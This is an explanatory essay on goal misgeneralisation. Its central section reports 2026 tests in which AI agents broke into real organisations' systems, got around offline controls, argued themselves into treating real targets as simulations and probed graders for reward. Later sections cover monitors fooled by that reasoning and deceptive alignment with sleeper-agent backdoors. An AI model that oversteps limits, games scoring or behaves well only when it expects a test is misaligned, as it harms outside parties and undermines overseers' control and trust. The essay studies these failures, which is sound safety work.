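These results favour the triggered-behaviour explanation, but both explanations can be partly true. Dubiński and colleagues note that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without coding cues and 65% of the time with them. They suggest that training produces one tendency that appears everywhere and another that depends on context. Safety training may remove the general tendency, which ordinary tests detect, but leave much of the context-dependent one.

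A third possible explanation, which can be easy to miss from behaviour alone, is that the model has one wrong goal but behaves well whenever it expects a test. Chat-like questions may look more like tests than agent work does. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | One wrong goal | One wrong goal, hidden during tests | Several triggered behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
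| Change only the format | Little change | Changes if the format makes a test seem more or less likely | Worse if the format resembles the harmful training data |
| Change what the model could gain by misbehaving | Misbehaviour follows the gain | Follows the gain when the model expects no test | Little change if the cues stay the same |
| Tell the model it is being tested | Little change | Better behaviour | Little change, unless this is one of the cues |
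| Correct its behaviour in one setting | Improves in other settings too | Improves mainly where it expects a test | Improves mainly in similar settings |

The evidence on hidden goals is limited. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well, but they tested only two models, with small samples, and are not confident in the result. Expecting a test does not always improve behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues note that in one of the 2026 intrusions into real systems, a Claude model kept attacking real targets on the grounds that they were simulated.

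Attempts to change behaviour in one setting have had mixed effects elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour could make a model behave worse, mainly on the subject of the examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, misaligned behaviour on privacy tests reached 31.2% after training on privacy but only 13% after training on physical safety. This fits a model with separate behaviours better than one with a single goal. However, training on the advice conversations improved behaviour in agent tasks that looked nothing like them. Whether a correction spreads may therefore depend on what the training teaches, and a model's behaviour could become more unified or less so as training continues.

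Examining a model's internals could settle more than observing its behaviour can. Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b's activations to reconstruct the map it seemed to be using. On average, 57.9% of its mistaken moves would have been correct on that map, which suggests that many of them came from a wrong belief about the grid rather than a wrong goal. But when they replaced activations to test their influence, the model's moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. In the maze-solving network, changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the agent. The equivalent test for a misaligned language model would be to find the activations that produce misbehaviour in agent tasks, alter them, and see whether its behaviour under other triggers also changes. If one alteration changed behaviour under every trigger, that would be good evidence of a shared cause, though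 the cause could still be a general tendency rather than a goal.

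## The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which models entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were clearly competent in environments that nobody had planned for them. It is harder to establish what they were pursuing there and how training led them to pursue it.

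### What the companies reported

Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, called the flag, from a target machine. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, the earliest from April. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth, from January.

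| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | How the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its budget of text, after trying eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
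| Internal research model | A simulated copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). In September, it revised this view and reported two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

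OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software weakness to obtain a flag. The models got around the controls that kept them offline; nobody had left a connection open in this case. OpenAI at first described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In its fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called their actions misaligned and named cheating for reward and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 700 agents took part.

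On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two more cases, which it attributed to a combination of test configurations and more capable models. In the first, a model had been told it was offline and mistook a real website for its fictional target. This test was run at Irregular, the testing firm whose environment Anthropic had also used. In the second, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, but GPT-5.6 Sol twice used outside services in ways they had not authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Meta and Google confirmed cases too. CNN covered Meta's in August ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing"), and The Indian Express covered Google's in September ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout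 by Google's AI").

Such incidents have three possible explanations. The model may not have realised the systems were real, and would have stopped if it had. It may have learned to complete its task in any setting, because training never distinguished that goal from the intended one of completing the task within limits. Or training may have rewarded exceeding those limits, in which case the reward was at fault.

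### Whether the models would have stopped had they known

Anthropic tested whether correcting a mistaken belief would change what the models did. It went back to key moments in the transcripts, edited the evidence each model saw, and ran the model again from there.

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went outside the test environment about as often as before (about 45%) |
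| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It always dropped its original plan, but looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of reruns |
| Research model | An opening line in its own reasoning saying that the environment was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the line |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It still acted on the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
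| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | It acted on the site in 23%, mostly just reading pages |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted on the site |

Opus 4.7's relevant mistake was about permission. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter. Evidence that the company was real therefore gave it no new information, while evidence that it lacked permission changed its behaviour. But it rarely looked for such evidence, and its reasoning questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had.

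Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse as a mistake, because the model discounted evidence it could understand. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, in the period when it was actively trying to work out where it was.

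The timing also suggests that commitment to the plan affected Mythos 5's belief that the systems were not real. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether real systems might be affected. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model said they might be in up to 88% of answers. Much later, when it carried the plan out, it almost never said so. An ordinary misperception would probably not grow as evidence against it accumulated. Mythos 5 would have stopped if someone had told it plainly that the systems were real, but it was also avoiding that conclusion on its own.

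Each of these reruns starts partway through a record of the model's own attack, which is a weakness. The model may continue because it has already begun, like the investment agents that drifted after reading a record of earlier drift. Anthropic found a strong effect of this kind. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

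Fresh simulations avoid that problem, but models may treat them as fake. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Since it was fake, the runs cannot show what these models would do if they believed it was real.

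Agents' mistakes about their environment explain little of the Hugging Face case. One agent reasoned that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised, then returned to its goal of finding a solution. METR describes other agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. Some agents recognised the same thing and declined to take part.

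### Completing the task whatever the setting

Nearly everything a model can damage in training is simulated, so "complete the task" and "complete the task without harming outsiders" require much the same actions there, as "run right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was not real.

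Training may even push against caution. *TAP* (2026) studied agents given requests that are usually safe to carry out at once but cause harm in around 10% of episodes. Checking first nearly always prevents the harm, but it takes extra steps and so earns less when there is no danger. Across three benchmarks, acting directly earned more reward on average, even though harm occurred only when agents acted directly. Because checking first earns slightly less in nearly every episode, this pressure is stronger than the one on the corner-seeking mouse, which lost nothing by seeking the corner in ordinary mazes.

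If a model has learned to finish tasks in any setting, it should overstep limits outside hacking exercises too. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system operations that no model could complete without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, but Mythos 5.1 never did. The tendency therefore extends beyond hacking exercises in some models, but training a model to be capable does not inevitably produce it.

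Anthropic also reran the research model with an instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. In every run, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without that instruction, and carried on only after a fault in the test software blocked its attempts. Neither model behaved as though completing the task outweighed everything else. However, the promise of no penalty makes the first result harder to interpret, because a model concerned only with its score would also have ended the task.

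Anthropic also tried changing the training. It built tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. These are distinguishing levels, because an agent that insists on finishing does worse in them. The company took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training, trained a version of it with more of these and other alignment tasks, and compared that version with the released model. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

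The improvement could mean that the model had never had to tell the two goals apart, or that earlier rewards had taught it to overstep and it needed new rewards to unlearn the habit. Deciding between these explanations requires checking which behaviour training rewarded.

### When the reward favours breaking the rules

Goal misgeneralisation is the wrong diagnosis if the training reward already favoured the bad conduct. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives a precise condition for such a conflict. A task must be achievable within the rules, and yet:

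best reward within the rules < best reward outside the rules

Researchers can check the first part by carrying out a permitted solution themselves, and the second by showing that a forbidden route scores higher than any permitted one could.

The best evidence that something like this happened in real training comes from OpenAI. It found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect evaluation code and probe the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that training reinforced this behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but copied the original instead and received a high reward.

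*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, December 2026) explains when to expect this behaviour. It considers an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If violations still earn more reward on average after penalties, optimisation can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them intended.

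A simple version of the comparison, with illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on the task. Let success be worth 1 and a detected violation cost 2. Violations pay when:

(chance of success by breaking the rules) − 2 × (chance of detection) > (chance of success within the rules)

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for success and loses 2 if a monitor catches it breaking the rules. It succeeds 70% of the time by breaking the rules and 20% of the time within them. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the expected score is 0.5 for breaking the rules and 0.2 for obeying them. If it catches 30%, breaking the rules scores only 0.1, so obeying is better. But if the task is impossible within the rules, obeying scores zero, and breaking them is better even at 30% detection. Giving the agent 0.2 points for stopping honestly would then make stopping the better choice.

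Impossible tasks were central to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. But the calculation applies to training, and ExploitGym was a test, so the calculation is relevant to the incident only if training had included similar tasks and scored them similarly.

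Baum argues that optimisation can also favour motivated reasoning, even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. Anthropic's tests of its monitors show one way this could happen. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Baum also warns that alignment training may teach a model to respect rules only in settings that resemble that training, which would produce the gap between chat and agent work described earlier.

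Anthropic's training records give this account less support. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, so training did not obviously encourage them. In Opus 5, severe biased reasoning on the simulated tests fell as reinforcement learning went on, whereas Baum expects more training under the current approach to make models better at evading monitors. The analysis identifies which behaviour is rewarded under certain conditions, and a company can change those conditions by fixing flawed tasks and rewarding honest failure.

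The most direct way to test the reward's role is to change it and train again. Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Rewarding cheating can therefore cause this kind of conduct. This does not show that it caused Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos 5, which did worst in the simulated capture-the-flag exercise, was one of the eight models that never carried out the attack.

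A model trained with such rewards might care about the task or about the score itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted more as if they cared about the score. Most already had the correct flag but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first account had suggested that they wanted to steal answers.

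*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of motive by giving models contrasting beliefs. Researchers could apply the method to these incidents by giving two copies of a model the same impossible task, leading one to believe that graders reward only finding the flag and the other to believe that they reward stopping. If only the first copy oversteps its limits, it is pursuing the score. If both do, the goal they learned does not depend on what they expect the graders to reward.

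## Whether ability carries over to new settings better than goals do

The evidence so far is mixed. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but lost the intended goal when the coin moved, while several robot arms lost most of their skill when a camera moved. Many safety researchers still expect that, as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will carry over to new settings more reliably than their intended goals. They argue that training is often consistent with more than one goal, that agents get corrective feedback from the world on mistaken beliefs but not on mistaken goals, and that wrong goals can be easier to learn. Critics reply that goals may carry over further than abilities, or that behaviour does not divide cleanly into abilities and goals.

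### When training fits two goals equally well

If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, rewarding good behaviour cannot favour one over the other. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues make this point precise. They compare the goal that training rewards, U, with another possible goal, Ũ, using two definitions:

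- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some condition in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that behaves optimally for U in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal.

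The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every condition, inside and outside training. Because the training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so the method may produce it. Because the goals diverge, there is a new condition in which the agent pursues Ũ perfectly and performs very badly on U. The proof also works if the ambiguity runs in only one direction, meaning that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is optimal for U but not the reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their non-distinguishing mazes this way.

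Friedl and colleagues illustrate their terms with a weather reporter, an AI system that receives measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. While the wind gauge works, an agent that aims to repeat the reading gives the same answers as one that aims to report the actual wind. If the gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the agent that repeats readings will report calm weather in a gale. A capable agent that aims to report the actual wind will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

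Sunshine is harder, because no instrument in the example records it. The developers can score answers only against their own best guess. If their guesses are always right in training, the agent can earn full reward either by saying what it believes or by predicting their guess. If the guesses are also sometimes wrong elsewhere, the lemma implies that training may produce the agent that predicts guesses. If the developers make mistakes in training too, and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is optimal by the reward will repeat those mistakes, even when it knows the right answer.

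The word "may" matters in the lemma because Friedl and colleagues count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The lemma therefore gives no probability that training will produce an agent with the wrong goal, and an agent with the intended goal remains just as possible. It also assumes perfect behaviour in training, which real agents seldom achieve. It implies that in practice something other than the training score has to select the intended goal, such as a tendency of the network to learn one goal rather than the other, or feedback based on the agent's internals.

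Ambiguity affects abilities too. Nam and colleagues showed that a world model can fit an expert's recordings perfectly and still fail at a new task. Ambiguity alone therefore gives no reason to expect goals to carry over worse than abilities. To expect that, we would need some factor that determines what an agent can do without also determining what it pursues.

### Whether the world corrects beliefs but not goals

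In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a reason to expect ability to carry over better than goals. He describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well". He argues that very different kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking because the same simple logic underlies them all, just as the same arithmetic applies whenever people add up apples or share them out. This logic leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, and Soares sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards the ones people prefer.

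A common version of the argument attributes the difference to feedback. A delivery robot that wrongly believes the lift is on the left will meet a wall, and it has to correct the belief before it can deliver anything upstairs. But if the robot wrongly takes parcels to the main entrance, it can get there without running into anything that reveals the mistake. Almost any task can teach an agent arithmetic, but it can learn where people want their parcels only from people or from rewards they design.

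Friedl and colleagues give this contrast some formal support. They prove that if an agent has enough information about a variable, and is competent enough across a wide range of changes, its best guesses about that variable will always be correct. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem and so shares its restrictions, such as the requirement that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. No similar threshold guarantees that the agent will report its guesses honestly.

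Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to carry over to fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not. Greater ability would also tend to break existing safeguards. For example, training might teach a system to accept being switched off, but being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, and a system that plans better is also better at removing such obstacles.

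Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced minds capable of landing on the moon without ever selecting for rocket engineers. People did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal, though, and they invented condoms once they understood reproduction. This is a striking case, but only one, and natural selection could not inspect a brain or add a training example to prevent an expected problem. Soares accepts that people who can foresee such problems have a better chance of avoiding them.

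Evidence from trained agents supports part of the argument. The agent that learned to follow its companion could observe its reward falling but still followed the misleading companion. However, feedback from the environment did not correct the robot arm that closed its gripper on empty space, either. After training, a policy corrects its mistakes only if it learned during training to respond to evidence of them.

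An agent that can respond to evidence may still keep a false belief if the belief does not hinder it. Claude Mythos 5 continued to treat real computer systems as simulated while signs to the contrary accumulated, and this mistake never stopped it from making progress on its task. Feedback from the environment pushes an agent to correct the beliefs it needs for success. Getting those beliefs right is enough to make a capable agent dangerous if it has the wrong goal, but the agent may still be wrong about whom it is harming.

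Developers correct models' goals to some extent by rewarding replies that people prefer. But this feedback is available only where someone has set up a reward and can judge the result, whereas a wrong belief about lifts can cause trouble, and so provide feedback, in any building with a lift.

Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares sees a model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence against it, and admits that sceptics may stay unconvinced until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. Behaviour has not steadily worsened as recent models have become more able. In Anthropic's simulated tasks outside hacking, for example, Mythos 5 often tried to cross a boundary, but its successor Mythos 5.1 never did. This is evidence that developers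 can improve behaviour from one model to the next, although Soares's claim is about systems whose abilities reach much further.

### Wrong goals that are easier to learn

An agent could also learn the wrong goal because training favours it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect agents to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, and sometimes a wrong goal correlates better than the intended one. If the people who score a model's answers hold some false beliefs, a model that tries to be convincing will earn more reward than one that tries to tell the truth. The reward is at fault there, but a correct reward can also reinforce a wrong goal. Many tasks require an agent to acquire resources first, so training on a wide range of tasks could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. The agent that hoarded keys is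 a small example of this.

Ngo and colleagues also expect training to favour simple goals, which can help designers as well as hinder them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French too. "Follow instructions" is a simpler rule than "follow instructions in English", and in this case it was closer to what people wanted.

The maze with cheese on a dish is the clearest test of whether ease of learning matters. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish conspicuous, ordinary training failed more readily, even though the intended goal and the reward stayed the same.

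It is much harder to predict which goal a network will learn easily, as the unexpected preferences of the yellow-line agents showed. The general claim is well supported, but it does little to help designers work out which proxy to look for.

### The case for goals carrying over further

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge builds on a conjecture, from a paper on training language models, that a reward model, which scores outputs, usually generalises better than the policy that produces them. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In language models, the reward model is often a small addition to a much larger network, and it works well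 with little training devoted to it.

Millidge adds that a system can learn human values from human writing with almost no extra effort, because people discuss their values constantly. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging than when acting. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but it has no equally safe assumption to make when it is unsure how to cross a river.

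The cautious rule works only if the system registers uncertainty when it should, and the CoinRun agent did not. Millidge also acknowledges that a policy trained hard against a reward model may exploit that model's errors, and that it is not fully clear how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without planning.

Millidge and Soares disagree largely because they answer different questions. Millidge concludes that capable systems are increasingly unlikely to misunderstand human values. Soares could accept this, since a system may understand a goal without pursuing it. Steven Byrnes, in *Sharp left turn discourse*, traces the dispute to the starting assumption. Optimists start with an AI that is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, and infer that this motive will guide it in many situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motive.

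Language models have an advantage over the game-playing agents here. The CoinRun agent would probably have had to learn to recognise the coin before it could pursue it. A model trained on human text already has some representation of honesty and kindness, and further training may only need to make it act on them. But human text also describes flattery and cheating, so the model has learned about the wrong goals too, and further training still has to distinguish them from the right ones.

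In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI tested how far good behaviour spreads. They trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, but without those conversations. The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and harmful actions by agents.

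In a narrower experiment, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. In the reverse experiment, they left health and science out of the added conversations, and the model still gave better answers about health.

The improvements also survived some attempts to undo them. Prompts telling the model to adopt a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful health advice worked equally well on both. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the one trained on beneficial traits was far more resistant to misbehaving on other subjects. The comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the test could not show how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits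 rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

These results count against a general rule that abilities carry over to new settings but good behaviour does not. They fit the view that a language model's habits spread widely, whether good or bad. Training on insecure code or on cheating can spread misbehaviour in much the same way. The evaluations are weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model that behaved well only when it expected a test could also have improved on most of them.

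### Whether behaviour contains a goal at all

Comparing how well goals and abilities carry over assumes that an agent has both and that observers can tell them apart. Hadshar considered the possibility that it matters less than it seems whether a system has a wrong goal or only behaves as if it does. If a capable system behaves as though it has a wrong goal, the consequences are the same whether or not it represents that goal internally.

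Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty does not go away with more observation. They study how to infer what people want from what they do, and they divide a person's behaviour into two parts:

p(R) = π

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a "planner" p turns a reward function R, which represents what a person wants, into the person's policy π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the first into the second. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Someone who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation could therefore attribute any goal to them and still be consistent with their behaviour.

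The same is true of a machine. Suppose the delivery robot leaves every parcel at the main entrance. The table lists five explanations that fit everything the robot does.

| Goal attributed to the robot | Competence attributed to the robot |
|---|---|
| Get parcels to the main entrance | Plans well |
| Get parcels to reception | Plans well, but always mistakes the main entrance for reception |
| Keep parcels away from the main entrance | Always chooses the worst action for its goal |
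| Make whatever move it is about to make | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| None | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the goal |

The robot's behaviour does not rule out the last three explanations, though most people would reject them at once. Testing it in more buildings would not help, because each explanation predicts the same behaviour everywhere. Even a test in a building with reception upstairs can distinguish between the first two goals only if the observer assumes the robot is competent, since otherwise the observer can always attribute the result to a mistake.

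Choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a sensible goal from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so explanations that only restate the policy, like the last two in the table, are about as short as possible. The third explanation is the first with both the planner and the reward function reversed, so the two are almost the same length.

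They also argue that a sensible account of a human is longer than these trivial ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. This part is a conjecture, and it applies less to simple agents. If a maze-solving agent always takes the shortest path to a corner, "it plans well and its goal is the corner" is a very short description. But the reversed explanation is just as short, so some further assumption is still needed.

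Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone cannot establish them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. A common one is that an agent usually picks good actions for its goal and makes occasional random mistakes. Langosco and colleagues build this assumption into their test for goal-directed behaviour, so the test never classifies a robot heading straight for the entrance as trying to avoid it. The assumption works well in a gridworld, but less well for humans, whose mistakes are often systematic.

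Looking inside the agent can also help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand he could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

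If Alice were a computer program, we could settle the matter by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But we would still have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really stands for that. Neural networks have no such labels, so researchers have to establish what each internal value represents. Mini and colleagues did this when they moved a maze agent's target by editing the values that tracked the cheese.

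The distinction between goals and competence is still useful, but any measurement on Mikulik's two axes depends on assumptions about what competent behaviour looks like. Almost any reasonable assumption gives the same answer for an agent that steers round every obstacle to reach the same corner. When a language model's behaviour changes with the format of a question, the answer can depend on the assumptions chosen, so researchers need to say which they are using.

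### Why a better world model can make things worse

The distinction matters for safety because making an agent more competent can help or do harm, depending on its goal. Ngo and colleagues explain this with an agent that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts the outcomes of its actions, and a learned reward model, which scores those outcomes. A better transition model should reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, better predictions help the agent pursue the wrong outcome more effectively.

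Suppose a hospital delivery robot's reward model gives its highest score to parcels at the main entrance, although they belong at reception. With a poor map, the robot takes half of its parcels to the entrance and gets stuck with the other half, which a porter then carries to reception. With a perfect map, the robot never gets stuck and takes every parcel to the entrance, so correct deliveries fall from half to none.

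Greater ability can also give an agent with some good goals more opportunities to do harm. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but whose idea of honesty is slightly faulty. While it can think of only a few ways to make money, the fault may never matter. As it becomes able to find many more, it becomes more likely to find a profitable one that fits its own idea of honesty but is dishonest by human standards, even though the fault has not grown.

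Making a model more capable therefore does not by itself correct a wrong goal. It can help indirectly, since a more capable model may understand its instructions better or help people find faults in another model, but only if training or oversight uses that extra ability to correct the goal. When an agent fails less often after an upgrade, someone still needs to check whether it is pursuing the intended goal.

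### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

A sufficiently capable agent might behave well in training because it has the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that knows it is in training and has a long-term goal its designers did not intend. High reward makes the designers more likely to trust and deploy the agent. It also makes training less likely to change the agent's goal, because training reinforces whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The agent therefore has two reasons to do what its designers want while training lasts. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

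Whether training corrects a wrong goal depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that cares only about its next step will act on the wrong goal immediately, lose reward, and be corrected. An agent that plans further ahead can choose the rewarded action throughout training and act on its own goal afterwards. Its behaviour in training is then identical to that of an agent with the intended goal, so no score based on that behaviour can distinguish the two.

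Deceptive alignment is a special case of ambiguous training, but it is harder to fix than the ambiguity in the corner maze, where designers could move the cheese and see which way the mouse went. A deceptively aligned agent would go to the cheese wherever they put it, as long as it believed it was still in training. Searching for high-regret levels has the same limitation, because an agent that can tell when it is in real use is responding to a cue that the training levels lack.

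The argument requires an agent that has long-term goals, knows about its own training and can notice when training has ended. A later version of Ngo and colleagues' paper cites a 2024 experiment on behaviour of this kind. Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well in training and badly in use, with the date in the prompt as the signal, and in the largest models this behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would create it.

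Testers can look for the difference by making an agent believe that nobody is training or watching it any more. If it then behaves badly, they learn something its training record could not show. If it behaves well, it may have the intended goal or may have recognised the test.
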